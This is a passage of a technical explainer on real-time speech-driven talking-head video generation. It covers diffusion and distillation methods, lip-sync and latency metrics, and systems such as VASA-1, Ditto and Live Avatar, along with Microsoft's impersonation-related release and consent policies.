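# Real-time talking-head video from speech: diffusion methods, dubbing quality and impersonation

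## How speech becomes a moving face, and what real time requires

Talking-head generation software takes a recording of speech and either a picture or earlier footage of a person, and makes video of that person speaking. Film studios can use it to dub actors into other languages, and companies use it to give voice assistants a face. The same tools can fabricate video of real people saying things they never said. Early systems such as Wav2Lip, from 2020, relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones. These systems ran fast, but *Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as blurred and inconsistent from frame to frame. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over repeated steps, produced much better pictures but took far longer. A good deal of research has since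 gone into making them faster.

### Three tasks with different inputs

Portrait animation generates a video from one still image and a speech recording. The model has to invent the head movements, blinks and expressions, because the photograph contains none of them.

Visual dubbing changes the mouth in an existing video to match new speech, while keeping the original head pose, lighting and background. *Mask-Free Audio-driven Talking Face Generation for Enhanced Visual Quality and Identity Preservation* (2025) treats this as a fundamentally different task from portrait animation and recommends editing the original frames wherever their detail matters, as in film dubbing.

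Face swapping uses pictures of one person to put their face onto video of another. The second person's movements drive the result, not speech alone. This matters when assessing reports of impersonation, because a live face swap needs someone in front of a camera for the whole call, whereas portrait animation needs a photograph and a voice.

### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix real video with random noise in known proportions and have a network learn to undo the mixing. Cho and colleagues use a variant with the name rectified flow, in which the mixture is a plain weighted average:

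x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · noise

Here x_0 is the real video and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). At t = 0.25 the mixture is three-quarters video. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from video to noise at a constant velocity, v = noise − x_0. The network receives the mixture, t, the portrait and the speech, and learns to predict v.

Generation runs the line backwards. The program starts at t = 1 with nothing but noise, gets a velocity from the network, and moves a short distance Δt towards the clean end:

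x_next = x_t − Δt · v

Each such pass is a denoising step. With a perfect prediction, one step would be enough. Put v = noise − x_0 and Δt = t into the update, and the noise cancels, leaving x_0. Real predictions fall short of this because many different videos fit the same portrait and the same sentence. Faced with pure noise, the network has learned to predict something close to their average, and an average of many mouths is a soft one. Taking many small steps lets it commit gradually and correct itself on the way. When Cho and colleagues stopped a large model after one step, they found the face and rough mouth timing already in place, but the fine lip shapes appeared only over the full 50 steps. Those steps are not evenly spaced, either. After 30 of the 50, t is still 0.769, so the model spends most of its effort where the picture is mostly noise. (Some authors run the clock the other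 way. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *LeapTalk*, put noise at t = 0 in their equations, which changes the signs and nothing else.)

The diffusion model works in a latent space, a much smaller grid of numbers into which a separate network first compresses the video. Cho and colleagues compress 81 frames of 512 × 512 pixels into 21 latent frames of 64 × 64 positions with 16 numbers at each, which reduces about 64 million numbers to about 1.4 million. The first latent frame represents only the opening video frame, and each later one represents four. After denoising, a decoder turns the latents back into pixels, which also takes time. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from the company Runway that animates characters for live conversation. The service's decoder needs 114 ms for every four frames, so the engineers gave it its own graphics processor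 (GPU).

### How the speech gets in

The raw sound wave is a poor predictor of mouth shape, because two people saying "ba" produce quite different waves with much the same lip movements. Talking-head models therefore pass the recording through a network already trained on large amounts of speech, and use its internal features. Zhang and Liu, like Cho and colleagues, use wav2vec 2.0, which learned from audio without needing transcripts. Other systems take features from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026), an open system for live avatars, uses HuBERT, a relative of wav2vec. HuBERT outputs a set of 1,024 numbers fifty times a second, and AVTR-1 averages neighbouring pairs of sets to get one for each frame of 25-frames-per-second (FPS) video.

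Live use complicates this step because speech encoders draw on the sound before and after each moment, and in a live call the later sound does not exist yet. Kravtsov and colleagues trained their motion model on features from complete recordings, then retrained the encoder to reproduce those features from a window of 13 frames, about half a second. Agarwal and colleagues found that the public release of Live Avatar, a large portrait-animation model, encodes the whole audio file before it starts generating video, so it cannot run from a live voice as it stands, whatever its frame rate.

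Even with good features, a model may follow the speech only loosely, since a vaguely moving mouth is a safe guess. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) strengthens the speech's influence. During training, engineers remove the speech from a fraction of the examples, one in ten for Cho and colleagues, so that the network can also predict without it. During generation, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

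v_guided = v_without + s · (v_with − v_without)

At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction. Values above 1 move the prediction further in the direction the speech was already shifting it. Cho and colleagues use 4.5 for their large model. Zhang and Liu compute the prediction without speech by replacing the speech features with zeros. Kravtsov and colleagues compute four predictions at once, which lets them separately adjust the influence of the avatar's voice, the other speaker's voice and the portrait. Guidance requires more computation, since even plain guidance takes 100 predictions for 50 steps.

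Even a single prediction takes a lot of computation. Most current video models are transformers, which use attention to compare every patch of the clip with every other, so the work grows with the square of the clip's length. A clip of 21 latent frames involves 21 × 21 = 441 frame-to-frame comparisons in every layer, on every pass, and a clip ten times as long involves 44,100. If a model instead works through the video in chunks of three latent frames and compares each chunk with at most seven latent frames, the longer clip needs at most 1,470. Whole-clip attention also requires the entire recording at the start, and no frame is ready until all of them are.

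Zhang and Liu timed five models that take between 30 and 51 steps, using one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. The models produced between 0.15 and 0.52 FPS, so one second of 25 FPS video took between 48 seconds and nearly three minutes. Faster systems generate video in chunks and use distillation, which trains a student model to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. Generating in chunks causes drift, in which likeness and picture quality decay as the model builds on its own output.

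### Scoring the result

Claims that a fast model "keeps quality" are based on a few automatic scores. Two come from SyncNet, a network that measures how well a short clip of a mouth matches a short stretch of audio.

- Sync-D is the distance SyncNet finds between mouth and sound at their best alignment, and lower is better.
- Sync-C is the confidence of that match, meaning how far the best alignment stands out from the others, and higher is better.
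- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) is a statistical distance between generated and real frames taken as single pictures, and lower is better.
- FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) is the same kind of distance for video clips, so that jerky motion and flicker count as well, and lower is better.
- Identity similarity, often CSIM, is the closeness of the generated face to the reference face according to a face-recognition network, with 1 for a perfect match.

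For scale, the real clips in the main test of Cho and colleagues score 7.95 on Sync-C and 6.92 on Sync-D. Comparisons mean little unless the scores come from the same table. For example, *AvatarForcing* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 47 for the older model Hallo3 on the face-video collection CelebV-HQ, while Zhang and Liu report 842.

The SyncNet scores also don't measure the lag between voice and lips, which matters a great deal in a call. The usual procedure shifts the audio against the video by up to 15 frames in each direction and keeps the best match. At 25 FPS, 15 frames is 600 ms, so a video whose lips trail the voice by a constant half-second can score as well as one with no lag.

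### Three measures of speed

Throughput is the number of frames a system generates per second. To run in real time, a system must consistently generate each chunk in less time than the chunk takes to play. At Runway's 24 FPS, a chunk of four frames lasts 166.7 ms, and the production system of Agarwal and colleagues takes 159.3 ms to denoise it. The margin is so thin that individual slow steps matter as well as the average. One step in every 42 takes 263 ms because the model has to reset its position counters, and a small buffer of finished frames hides the delay from the viewer. Between August and October 2026, about one in 180 sessions lasting at least a second averaged 23.5 FPS or lower.

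Time to first frame is the wait between starting the model and receiving its first frame. Kravtsov and colleagues use a small model to generate facial motion and a separate renderer to produce the picture. On a data-centre GPU (an Nvidia L40S), they get the first frame after 42 ms and a full five-frame chunk after 71 ms. The chunk plays for 200 ms, so the system generates video faster than it plays. On a cheaper gaming card, the RTX 3060 Ti, the chunk takes 207 ms and the system slowly falls behind.

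A model that generates the whole clip at once outputs no frames until all of them are finished. The large 50-step model of Cho and colleagues runs at 0.38 FPS, so an 81-frame clip takes about 213 seconds. Their results table labels this figure, 213.72, as milliseconds, but it matches the frame rate only if the unit is seconds. The other entries in that column need the same correction.

The measured delay also depends on when timing starts. A new session of Runway Characters released its first frames 5.4 to 9.9 seconds after a server picked up the task, because the system has to encode a new portrait and fill its memory before it reaches full speed.

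End-to-end delay is the time from a spoken sound to the matching mouth movement on the viewer's screen. High throughput does not guarantee a short delay. The table gives frame rates and the published figures closest to end-to-end delay. Agarwal and colleagues measured the first three rows on the same four GPUs, and Cui and colleagues reported the last row for their own single-GPU system.

| System | Throughput | Delay | Interval measured |
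|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Characters | 24.8 FPS | 0.29 s | speech for a chunk arrives → its frames are ready on the server |
| Live Avatar, four steps as released | 21.3 FPS | 1.43 s | same |
| Live Avatar, cut to three steps | 42.3 FPS | 1.13 s | same |
| AvatarForcing | about 29 FPS | 0.51 s | speech features for a frame arrive → that frame leaves the model |

With three denoising steps, Live Avatar generates frames much faster than Runway's system but takes almost four times as long to deliver each chunk. It runs successive steps on different GPUs, like an assembly line, so it can have high throughput, with chunks finishing often, despite the long delay as each chunk passes through every step. Agarwal and colleagues instead split each calculation across three GPUs, so every chunk finishes sooner.

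The last column matters as much as the numbers. When Agarwal and colleagues gathered the delays that other groups had published, they found that hardly any two covered the same interval. One figure included the time spent collecting speech, and another covered a single generation cycle at start-up. For two systems, the sources gave a "latency" without defining it.

### A floor under the delay

Part of the delay does not depend on the speed of the model. A system that generates a chunk in one go needs the speech for that chunk before it can start, and live speech arrives at one second per second. This gives a simple lower bound:

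delay ≥ (frames in chunk ÷ frame rate) + computing + decoding + transmission

For a chunk of 12 frames at 25 FPS, the first term is 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48 s. Even with an infinitely fast model and a perfect network, the lips would appear 480 ms after the sound. The delay is the same for every frame in the chunk, because the twelfth frame's sound comes 440 ms after the first frame's, and the twelfth frame also plays 440 ms after the first.

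Suppose that computing and decoding the 12 frames together take 240 ms, a rate of 50 FPS. The minimum delay, excluding transmission, rises to 720 ms. Doubling the model's speed cuts it to 600 ms, while halving the chunk to six frames at the original speed cuts it to 360 ms. Once a model is comfortably faster than playback, shortening the chunks reduces the delay more than speeding up the model.

Agarwal and colleagues included the wait for incoming speech when they tested Live Avatar, which generates video in blocks of 12 frames. They started each block only when its 0.48 s of speech would have arrived. Generating the frames on five GPUs then took another 1.41 s, so the delay between the first sound in a block and its matching video was almost 1.9 s, not counting network delay.

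Short chunks give the model less information about upcoming speech. Lips prepare for a sound before it is audible, so several designers accept extra delay to recover some of that information. Kravtsov and colleagues use five-frame chunks but condition each on a further 205 ms of speech. Cui and colleagues output one small block at a time while working on three later ones, and found that this improved stability over long videos more than extra denoising steps did. They report a look-ahead of 0.48 s, nearly all of their 0.51 s delay. The look-ahead figure may be too low, since they define the blocks in latent frames and convert them to seconds at the frame rate of the finished video.

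The waiting term shrinks when the speech exists in advance. A recording for dubbing is complete from the start, and a voice agent (software that listens and answers aloud) often synthesises its reply faster than anyone could say it, so speech for several chunks arrives in a burst. Some waiting still remains, and Kravtsov and colleagues list four parts of it for their own system: up to 200 ms until the next chunk begins, 5 to 205 ms of silence to fill out a window, 200 ms until that window's turn comes, and a safety margin of 100 ms. These add up to about 0.3 to 0.7 s, although the system can produce a frame in 42 ms.

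Agarwal and colleagues measured a similar delay of 493 ms between the voice agent's first sound and the first speaking frame, plus roughly 190 ms for delivery. They later cut the denoising time for each chunk from 159.3 to 147.4 ms, but this did not shorten the delay because the decoder still had to wait for the next slice of speech.

None of these time savings helps when a person's live voice drives the generated face. Every sentence is then delayed by the full waiting time, some of which a fully synthetic caller can avoid.

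### How much delay people accept

Two recommendations from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, give the usual yardsticks. They measure different things.

According to the ITU's recommendation BT.1359, *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), viewers on average begin to notice a mismatch when the sound runs about 45 ms ahead of the picture or about 125 ms behind it. They stop accepting it at about 90 ms ahead or 185 ms behind. At 25 FPS, the lips can be barely one frame late before people notice. Generated faces tend to move after the voice, and viewers tolerate less delay in that direction. The thresholds come from viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia in the era of tube cameras. The recommendation's test conditions call for a newsreader on screen, so the thresholds describe attentive viewers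 watching a face that talks straight at them.

The ITU's recommendation G.114, *One-way transmission time* (2003), advises that most applications feel essentially immediate when the delay from mouth to ear is below 150 ms, although some highly interactive tasks may suffer even below 100 ms. It also sets a 400 ms ceiling for network planning. That ceiling covers the network alone, though people often quote it as the limit of what callers tolerate, and the ITU warns that treating the two kinds of delay side by side had caused confusion. The advice is based on a rating model for speech, and there was no agreed equivalent for interactive video, so the figures are a rough guide for video calls.

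A live talking face is limited by both recommendations. If a system with a 12-frame chunk sends the voice immediately and the picture when it is ready, the sound is at least 480 ms ahead, more than five times the acceptable limit. Holding the voice back until the lips are ready fixes this. Agarwal and colleagues attach to each frame its own slice of audio, as do Kravtsov and colleagues. Lips and voice then agree, but the whole delay moves into the conversation, where 480 ms is more than three times the 150 ms mark. For comparison, the ITU allows 260 ms for a signal to travel up to a satellite at 36,000 km and back, so the chunk alone adds nearly as much delay as two such hops. In 2003 the ITU already noted that video coders took several hundred milliseconds and that engineers delayed the sound considerably to keep it in step.

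Conversation with a software character has a different, perhaps looser, standard for delay because the system also has to generate the reply. In Runway's live sessions, the median gap between the end of the user's speech and the character's reply was 2.13 s, of which the voice agent took 1.42 s. The average gap between people is 208 ms, according to a 2009 cross-language study that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

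## VASA-1: generating facial motion first and the picture second

*VASA-1*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia (2024), speeds up portrait animation by running diffusion on something much smaller than a video. It uses diffusion only to generate a description of how a face and head move. A separate network then draws the frames from that description and a single photograph.

Xu and colleagues published VASA-1 in April 2024, when diffusion models that generated talking faces directly as video were far from real time. On a desktop PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, VASA-1 generated 512 × 512 video at 45 FPS offline and up to 40 FPS while streaming. They also report a "preceding latency" of 170 ms, which is closest to time to first frame and may not include the wait for incoming speech when the voice is live.

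### Separating a face from its movements

The first stage is a set of networks that split a picture of a face into four parts:

- an appearance volume, a three-dimensional grid of features that records what the face looks like in a neutral position
- an identity code
- a head pose code
- a facial dynamics code, which covers lips, expression, gaze and blinking together

A decoder network redraws the face from these four parts. The last two make up the motion code, which changes from frame to frame. The first two come from the photograph, so the program computes them only once.

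The split is only useful if each part holds nothing that belongs to another. This is hard to learn from ordinary video, where a skewed mouth often comes with a tilted head and people tend to look where their head points. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the networks on pairs of frames, A and B, from the same video. They put A's head pose on B, and B's facial dynamics on A. Both results should show the same person with A's pose and B's expression, so the training penalises any difference between them. Without this penalty, the system lost side glances and lopsided lips.

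A second penalty applies when the program transfers one person's motion to another person's face. A face-recognition network compares the result with the target face. In a test with 5,400 such clips, the penalty raised the average identity similarity from 0.72 to 0.80.

### Why motion is cheaper than video

In the second stage, a diffusion transformer learns to generate motion codes from speech. During training, it receives a noisy sequence of codes with the matching speech features and predicts the clean sequence. It processes a long recording in windows, using the last few frames of the previous window to keep the movement smooth. Xu and colleagues removed this context half the time during training because the first window of a recording has none.

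Most of the saving in computation comes from the small size of the motion code. *Ditto* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system with the same two stages, whose motion code has 265 numbers per frame. That makes 21,465 numbers for 81 frames, 64 times fewer than the roughly 1.4 million in the video latents of Cho and colleagues. The difference is larger in attention. Ditto processes 80 frames at a time with one position for each, so a layer makes 80 × 80 = 6,400 comparisons. The video latents have 86,016 positions, and even if a model merged every four into one, a layer would make about 462 million comparisons.

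The rest of the saving comes from drawing each frame only once:

time ≈ steps × (one pass over the motion) + frames × (one drawing)

At each diffusion step, VASA-1 runs only its motion network, which has about 29 million parameters, compared with about 200 million in its face model. A video diffusion model has to run its large network at every step.

The motion code also makes training easier because it leaves out identity, so the transformer can learn from thousands of speakers at once. Xu and colleagues used about 500,000 short clips of some 9,500 people. With a tenth of the clips, lip sync was just as good (Sync-C of 7.99 against 7.96), but FVD rose from 106 to 147 and the heads moved less.

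On 32 one-minute clips, mostly coaching sessions and lectures, VASA-1 had an FVD of 106 (lower is better), about half that of the best of three earlier systems. Real clips scored 29. None of the three earlier systems was an end-to-end diffusion model, which denoises the video itself, so this test shows little about how much quality VASA-1 loses by generating motion first.

### Controls for gaze, distance and emotion

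Much about a speaker's face, such as where they are looking, can't be determined from their voice. VASA-1 accepts three optional signals that specify some of these details.

Gaze direction is a pair of angles specifying where the speaker mainly looks. To label the training clips, Xu and colleagues ran a gaze estimator on every frame and took the dominant direction. Head distance is a single number that sets how large the face appears. The emotion offset strengthens or moderately shifts the emotion already in the voice. Xu and colleagues did not design it to pair a cheerful face with an angry recording.

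The program adds each signal to the sequence of noisy motion codes as extra entries, next to the speech features. Through attention, a single gaze entry can influence every frame in the window. In training, each signal is missing from one example in ten, which allows separate guidance for each. With the default settings, the guided prediction is

x_guided = x_full + 0.5 · (x_full − x_no speech) + 1.0 · (x_full − x_no gaze)

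where x_full is the prediction with all the signals. The 0.5 for speech corresponds to s = 1.5 in the earlier guidance formula, far gentler than the 4.5 of Cho and colleagues. Each step now needs three predictions, which is affordable because the network is small.

Guidance made only a modest difference to gaze. With speech guidance off, raising the gaze strength from 0 to 2 cut the average angular error from 5.73 to 5.06, so most of the gaze control comes from the gaze signal itself. Speech guidance had a larger effect, raising Sync-C from 7.13 to 7.96, above the 7.19 of the real clips. At a strength of 2.0 the score reached 8.30, but loud speech produced exaggerated mouth movements and the head jittered during fast speech. A Sync-C above that of real video can therefore indicate exaggerated motion.

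### Ditto: an open system with readable controls

Microsoft did not publish VASA-1's code. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, built Ditto partly from components that others had released and made their own code public. Their motion code comes from LivePortrait, an open system for transferring one person's expressions to a picture of another. LivePortrait represents a face by 21 points in three-dimensional space:

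x = c · R + δ + t

Here c holds the points for this person's face at rest, R is the head rotation, t is the head's position, and δ contains 63 numbers (21 points × 3 coordinates) that move the points to form an expression. Ditto's diffusion transformer generates R, t and δ from speech. The renderer then compares the new frame's points with the photograph's and warps the photograph's features to match.

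The separation of person and movement is imperfect here too, so Li and colleagues also gave the transformer the resting points c to let it fit the movement to the particular face. Without c, Sync-C fell from 8.07 to 6.93.

In VASA-1, no single number in the motion code has a known meaning. Li and colleagues worked out what each of Ditto's 63 numbers does by changing it slightly and rendering the same face each time. The 34th opens and closes the right eye, for instance, and the 58th opens the mouth. A user can therefore edit the motion before the picture is rendered, by limiting movement to part of the face or capping a value that would distort the expression. Ditto's transformer also takes an emotion label and the state of the eyes as input, along with the speech.

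This readable code helped Li and colleagues fix a fault seen in early tests, in which the avatar's eyes moved with its head and could not stay on the camera. During training the transformer had received the eye state of every frame, but in use it received only the one from the photograph. Li and colleagues filmed an actor who turned their head while looking steadily at the camera with a constant expression, so any change in δ had to come from the eyes. They fitted a formula that predicts this change from the head rotation, and Ditto adds the predicted change to each generated frame.

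For live use, Ditto encodes speech in 0.4 s units. These are too short to give a speech encoder enough context, so Ditto fills in the missing context with stored features from a fixed set of recordings. It generates motion in overlapping stretches and blends them, giving most weight to the frames near the middle of each stretch.

On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, the streaming version of Ditto takes 0.895 s to generate one second of video (about 28 FPS) and produces its first frame after 385 ms. The 385 ms delay is shorter than one 0.4 s unit of speech, so it apparently excludes the time a live speaker takes to say the first unit.

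Li and colleagues also cut the number of denoising steps from 50 to 10. Xu and colleagues had tried the same cut on VASA-1 but did not make it the default. The scores can be compared within each system but not directly between them, because the teams used different test clips.

| System | Steps | Sync-C | FVD | Head movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-1 | 50 | 7.96 | 106 | 0.316 |
| VASA-1 | 10 | 8.29 | 117 | 0.243 |
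| Ditto | 50 | 8.07 | 219 | not reported |
| Ditto | 10 | 8.11 | 231 | not reported |

Head movement here means the average change in head angle between neighbouring frames, and real clips in the VASA-1 test score 0.405. With fewer diffusion steps, Sync-C, a lip-sync score, rose slightly in both systems and FVD became somewhat worse. VASA-1's heads, which already moved less than real ones, moved 23% less with fewer steps. Lip-sync scores don't measure head movement, and Ditto's heads may also have moved less.

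Cutting Ditto's steps further would not help much. Its ten-step transformer takes 62 ms for every 200 ms of new video, while the renderer takes a larger share of the available time, 15 ms for each 40 ms frame.

### Does the motion code limit expression?

The renderer can only draw movements that the motion code can represent. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), who built the end-to-end streaming model *REST*, argue that this limit makes two-stage systems look less natural than models that denoise the video itself. They tested both kinds on HDTF, a collection of talking-head videos. On E-FID, which compares the expressions in generated and real video and is better when lower, the two-stage system Ditto scored 2.66, the worst of eight systems, and REST scored 0.93. Ditto's Sync-C was 5.46 and REST's was 8.34.

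Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with Ditto's own. On another sample from HDTF, Li and colleagues measured a Sync-C of 8.94. Wang and colleagues also report that Ditto took 18 s to make a 4.84 s clip on an A100, but the speed Li and colleagues measured on the same type of card implies about 3 s. Wang and colleagues list Ditto as unable to stream, although it has a streaming mode. They may have run Ditto in a slower or less suitable configuration, so their lip-sync and speed results are weak evidence against it.

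The complaint about expression has better support, because Ditto's developers found a similar weakness in their own system. Ten people compared pairs of videos from four systems. Ditto won 84% of its comparisons on visual quality and 81% on lip sync, but only 49% on the naturalness of expressions and head movements, behind the end-to-end models Hallo2 and EchoMimic at 59% each. Li and colleagues believe their motion code loses some quick, fine movement. The study was small, with only five pairs of portrait and recording.

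The weakness may lie more in particular motion codes than in the two-stage design. AniTalker, another system that generates a motion code, had an E-FID of 1.52 in the same HDTF test, better than the 2.32 of AniPortrait, which Wang and colleagues class as end-to-end. The test did not include VASA-1.

Some evidence suggests that VASA-1's motion code holds more detail than a standard face model. In *VASA-3D*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the code to drive a three-dimensional head. They first translated it into FLAME, a model of the human head whose range of expressions comes from scans of a few hundred people. When they also let the code deform the head directly, the lip-sync score Sync-C rose from 6.63 to 6.96 and the faces followed subtle expressions more closely.

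A code for the face leaves out some of what appears in a video. VASA-1 covers people only down to the torso and does not model the separate movement of hair and clothing, and its renderer can leave skin texture stuck in place as the head turns. An end-to-end model does not have these limits built in.

Two-stage systems, such as AVTR-1 from Kravtsov and colleagues, are still very fast in 2026. VASA-3D runs at 75 FPS with a 65 ms latency on an RTX 4090, but its default training takes about 18 hours on four A100s for each new portrait. The lead of two-stage systems over end-to-end models has narrowed. The diffusion network in REST, an end-to-end model, takes 4.4 s for a 4.84 s clip on an A100, about the same pace as streaming Ditto, though that time excludes the decoder.

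### Microsoft's decision not to release VASA-1

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that people could misuse their method to impersonate others. They pointed out that the videos still had identifiable flaws, and that a detector they had trained on VASA-1's output could tell its videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. Detecting fakes from an unfamiliar generator is harder. The photorealistic portraits in the paper show people who do not exist.

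In a research post of 15 April 2024, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft said it had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product, additional implementation details" or related offerings until it was certain the technology would be used responsibly. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft gave the risk of impersonation as its reason.

The paper still explained the design in some detail, including the structure of the code, the training penalties and the guidance settings. Li and colleagues complained that the missing source code had limited follow-up work, but about a year after Microsoft's statement they had an open system of the same kind, trained on only about 50 hours of video from 330 people. Withholding VASA-1 probably slowed others down, but it did not keep the capability scarce for long.

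In September 2025 Microsoft launched Copilot Portraits, which adds animated faces to its AI assistant. The feature uses VASA-1, according to a Copilot Discord server post cited in Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats*. In *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, Microsoft described 40 ready-made faces that are deliberately not photorealistic, and said the feature is for adults only and has time limits.

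Two months later a Microsoft employee posting as DONGLI (2025), in *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry*, announced a public preview of Photo Avatar, a service for developers that uses VASA-1 to animate a face from a single image. Developers can adjust the zoom and the head's position, rotation and amount of movement, according to Microsoft's *How to use text to speech avatar with real-time synthesis*.

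At first, Microsoft made avatars from customers' own photographs only through a manual process open to a small number of partners. In June it replaced this with a self-service tool for business customers (*Generally Available*, 2026). It now requires an authorised photograph and a video in which the person pictured gives consent (*Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes*, 2026).

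Microsoft can enforce its consent-video rule because the model runs on its servers. When someone runs Ditto on their own computer, no provider can ask for a consent video, so protection against impersonation depends more on watermarking and likeness law.

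## Live Avatar: streaming from a very large video model

End-to-end video models avoid the limits of a motion code, but they run their whole network at every denoising step. In *Live Avatar*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapted one such model, Wan-S2V, for streaming. Wan-S2V generates video from speech, a reference picture and a text description. It has 14 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as VASA-1's motion network, and runs at 0.25 FPS. The team, from Alibaba and four universities, modified it to run at 45 FPS on five data-centre GPUs.

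Most of that gain came from cutting the network passes for each chunk from 80 to four and running those four on different GPUs at the same time. The team also had to keep the person recognisable, because a streaming model builds on its own earlier output.

### Chunks and the cache

Wan-S2V processes a whole clip at once, so it cannot stream. Live Avatar divides the video into chunks of three latent frames, which become 12 video frames, or 0.48 s at 25 FPS. Each frame can attend to every frame in its own chunk and to earlier chunks, but not to later ones. The program can therefore finish one chunk and send it to the decoder without waiting for the rest of the recording.

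A cache lets the model use earlier frames without reprocessing them. In each attention layer, every patch of the picture has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer compares a patch's query with the keys of other patches and averages their values, giving more weight to close matches. The keys and values of a finished chunk no longer change, so the program stores them for later chunks to use.

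Live Avatar's cache holds four chunks plus one permanent frame showing the person, known as the sink frame. When the cache is full, the oldest chunk is deleted, so memory use and work per chunk stay constant however long the video runs. But apart from the sink frame, the model can use only about the last two seconds of video.

### Why quality drifts

The obvious way to train such a model is teacher forcing, in which the model learns to denoise the next chunk of a training video given the real earlier frames. In use, the earlier frames are ones it generated itself. These may be slightly too smooth or too saturated, unlike the frames it was trained on, so the next chunk comes out a little worse, and the errors build up from chunk to chunk.

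*Clean Forcing* (2026), which describes a way to reduce drift in video models, gives the classic worst-case estimate of how errors build up. Suppose each chunk adds an error of size ε and inherits the earlier errors. Chunk k then has an error of kε, and the total over K chunks is ε · K(K + 1)/2, which grows with the square of K. Ten chunks, about five seconds of video, give 55ε. A minute of video has 125 chunks and gives 7,875ε, which is 143 times the error for 12.5 times the length. A model that can recover from small errors accumulates much less error.

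Huang, Guo and colleagues measured drift by running several models on recordings of about ten seconds and of more than five minutes. They scored picture quality with Q-Align, a model that rates images, and used the image network DINOv2 to measure how well the subject stayed the same, with 1 for a perfect match. From the short recordings to the long ones, the picture quality of OmniAvatar, another large end-to-end model, fell from 4.49 to 2.86 and its subject similarity from 0.95 to 0.66. Wan-S2V's picture quality fell from 4.29 to 3.99 and its subject similarity from 0.95 to 0.80.

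The similarity score of the two-stage system Ditto barely changed (0.99 and 0.98) because it draws every frame from the same photograph. OmniAvatar's lip-sync score, Sync-C, rose from 6.77 to 8.00 on the long recordings. SyncNet measures only how well the mouth matches the sound, so a video can score highly even as the face deteriorates.

Diffusion forcing is a partial fix that adds random noise to the real earlier frames during training, with a separate noise level for each chunk, so that the model learns to work from imperfect context. Huang, Guo and colleagues used it for the first 25,000 training steps. But random noise is a poor substitute for a model's own errors, which tend to go in the same direction every time.

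### Self Forcing: training on the model's own output

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, tackle the mismatch by making training work the same way as use. They developed the method for models that generate video from text, and Live Avatar takes it over for speech. A training round goes as follows:

1. The program starts with an empty cache and picks one of the four denoising steps at random as the stopping point.
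2. It generates the first chunk from noise. At each step the network predicts the clean chunk, and the program mixes in fresh noise at a lower level before the next step. At the stopping point, the prediction counts as the finished chunk.
3. It stores that chunk in the cache and generates the next one from it, until the video is complete.
4. It compares the video as a whole with what real videos look like, and adjusts the network.

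Because the stopping point is random, all four steps get trained. To save memory, the program computes adjustments only for the last step of each chunk and does not trace errors back through the cache. A chunk therefore gets no correction through the cache for problems it causes later, and Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit what the model learns about long stretches of video.

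They tested the method on VBench, a set of automatic tests for generated video. All the models in the table use the same network, four denoising steps and the same final objective, and they differ only in the earlier frames used during training.

| Earlier frames used in training | Three latent frames at a time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real and clean (teacher forcing) | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real with added noise (diffusion forcing) | 82.76 | 80.56 |
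| The model's own (Self Forcing) | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating one latent frame at a time triples the number of handovers, and therefore the opportunities for error. Models trained on real frames lost two to four points, while the Self Forcing model lost almost nothing. It ran at 17 FPS on one Nvidia H100 and matched the slow model it came from, which scored 84.26 at 0.78 FPS. Self Forcing training took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s.

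Small differences between training and generation can still degrade the video. The first latent frame differs from the rest because it encodes a single picture. The model always had this frame during training, so the video began to flicker badly when the rolling cache deleted it. Huang, Li and colleagues fixed this by hiding the first chunk from the last one during training. Keeping the cache instead of recomputing it raised the speed on ten-second videos from 4.6 to 16.1 FPS.

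Live Avatar changes one detail of Self Forcing, which runs the network once more on each finished, clean chunk to produce the keys and values for the cache. Live Avatar skips this pass and stores the keys and values from the denoising steps, when the chunk was still partly noise. According to the Live Avatar project page, a noisy history steers the model towards taking movement from recent frames and stable detail from the sink frame.

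### Distribution matching distillation

Step 4 of Self Forcing has to judge a generated video that has no real counterpart for frame-by-frame comparison. Distribution matching distillation makes this possible, and also allows the model to use so few denoising steps. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for still images, where it cut the time per picture from 2,590 ms to 90 ms.

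Earlier distillation methods mostly trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output for each sample of noise. Yin and colleagues require only that the student's outputs, taken together, be hard to tell from real ones. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average over student outputs x of [log p_student(x) − log p_real(x)]

The value is large when the student often produces things that are rare in reality. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a video, but training only needs to know which way to change x to reduce D. The direction in which log-probability rises fastest is called the score, and a diffusion model can estimate it. Take a student output x and add noise to get x_t = α_t · x + σ_t · noise, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions (1 − t and t in rectified flow). If μ(x_t, t) is the network's prediction of the clean output, the score is

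s(x_t, t) = −(x_t − α_t · μ(x_t, t)) / σ_t²

The method uses two such networks. The teacher, which never changes, supplies the score of real video, s_real. A second network starts as a copy of the teacher and keeps training on the student's latest outputs, so it tracks the student and supplies s_fake. If the student G has parameters θ, the gradient is

∇θ D ≈ average of [ w_t · α_t · (s_fake(x_t, t) − s_real(x_t, t)) · ∂G/∂θ ]

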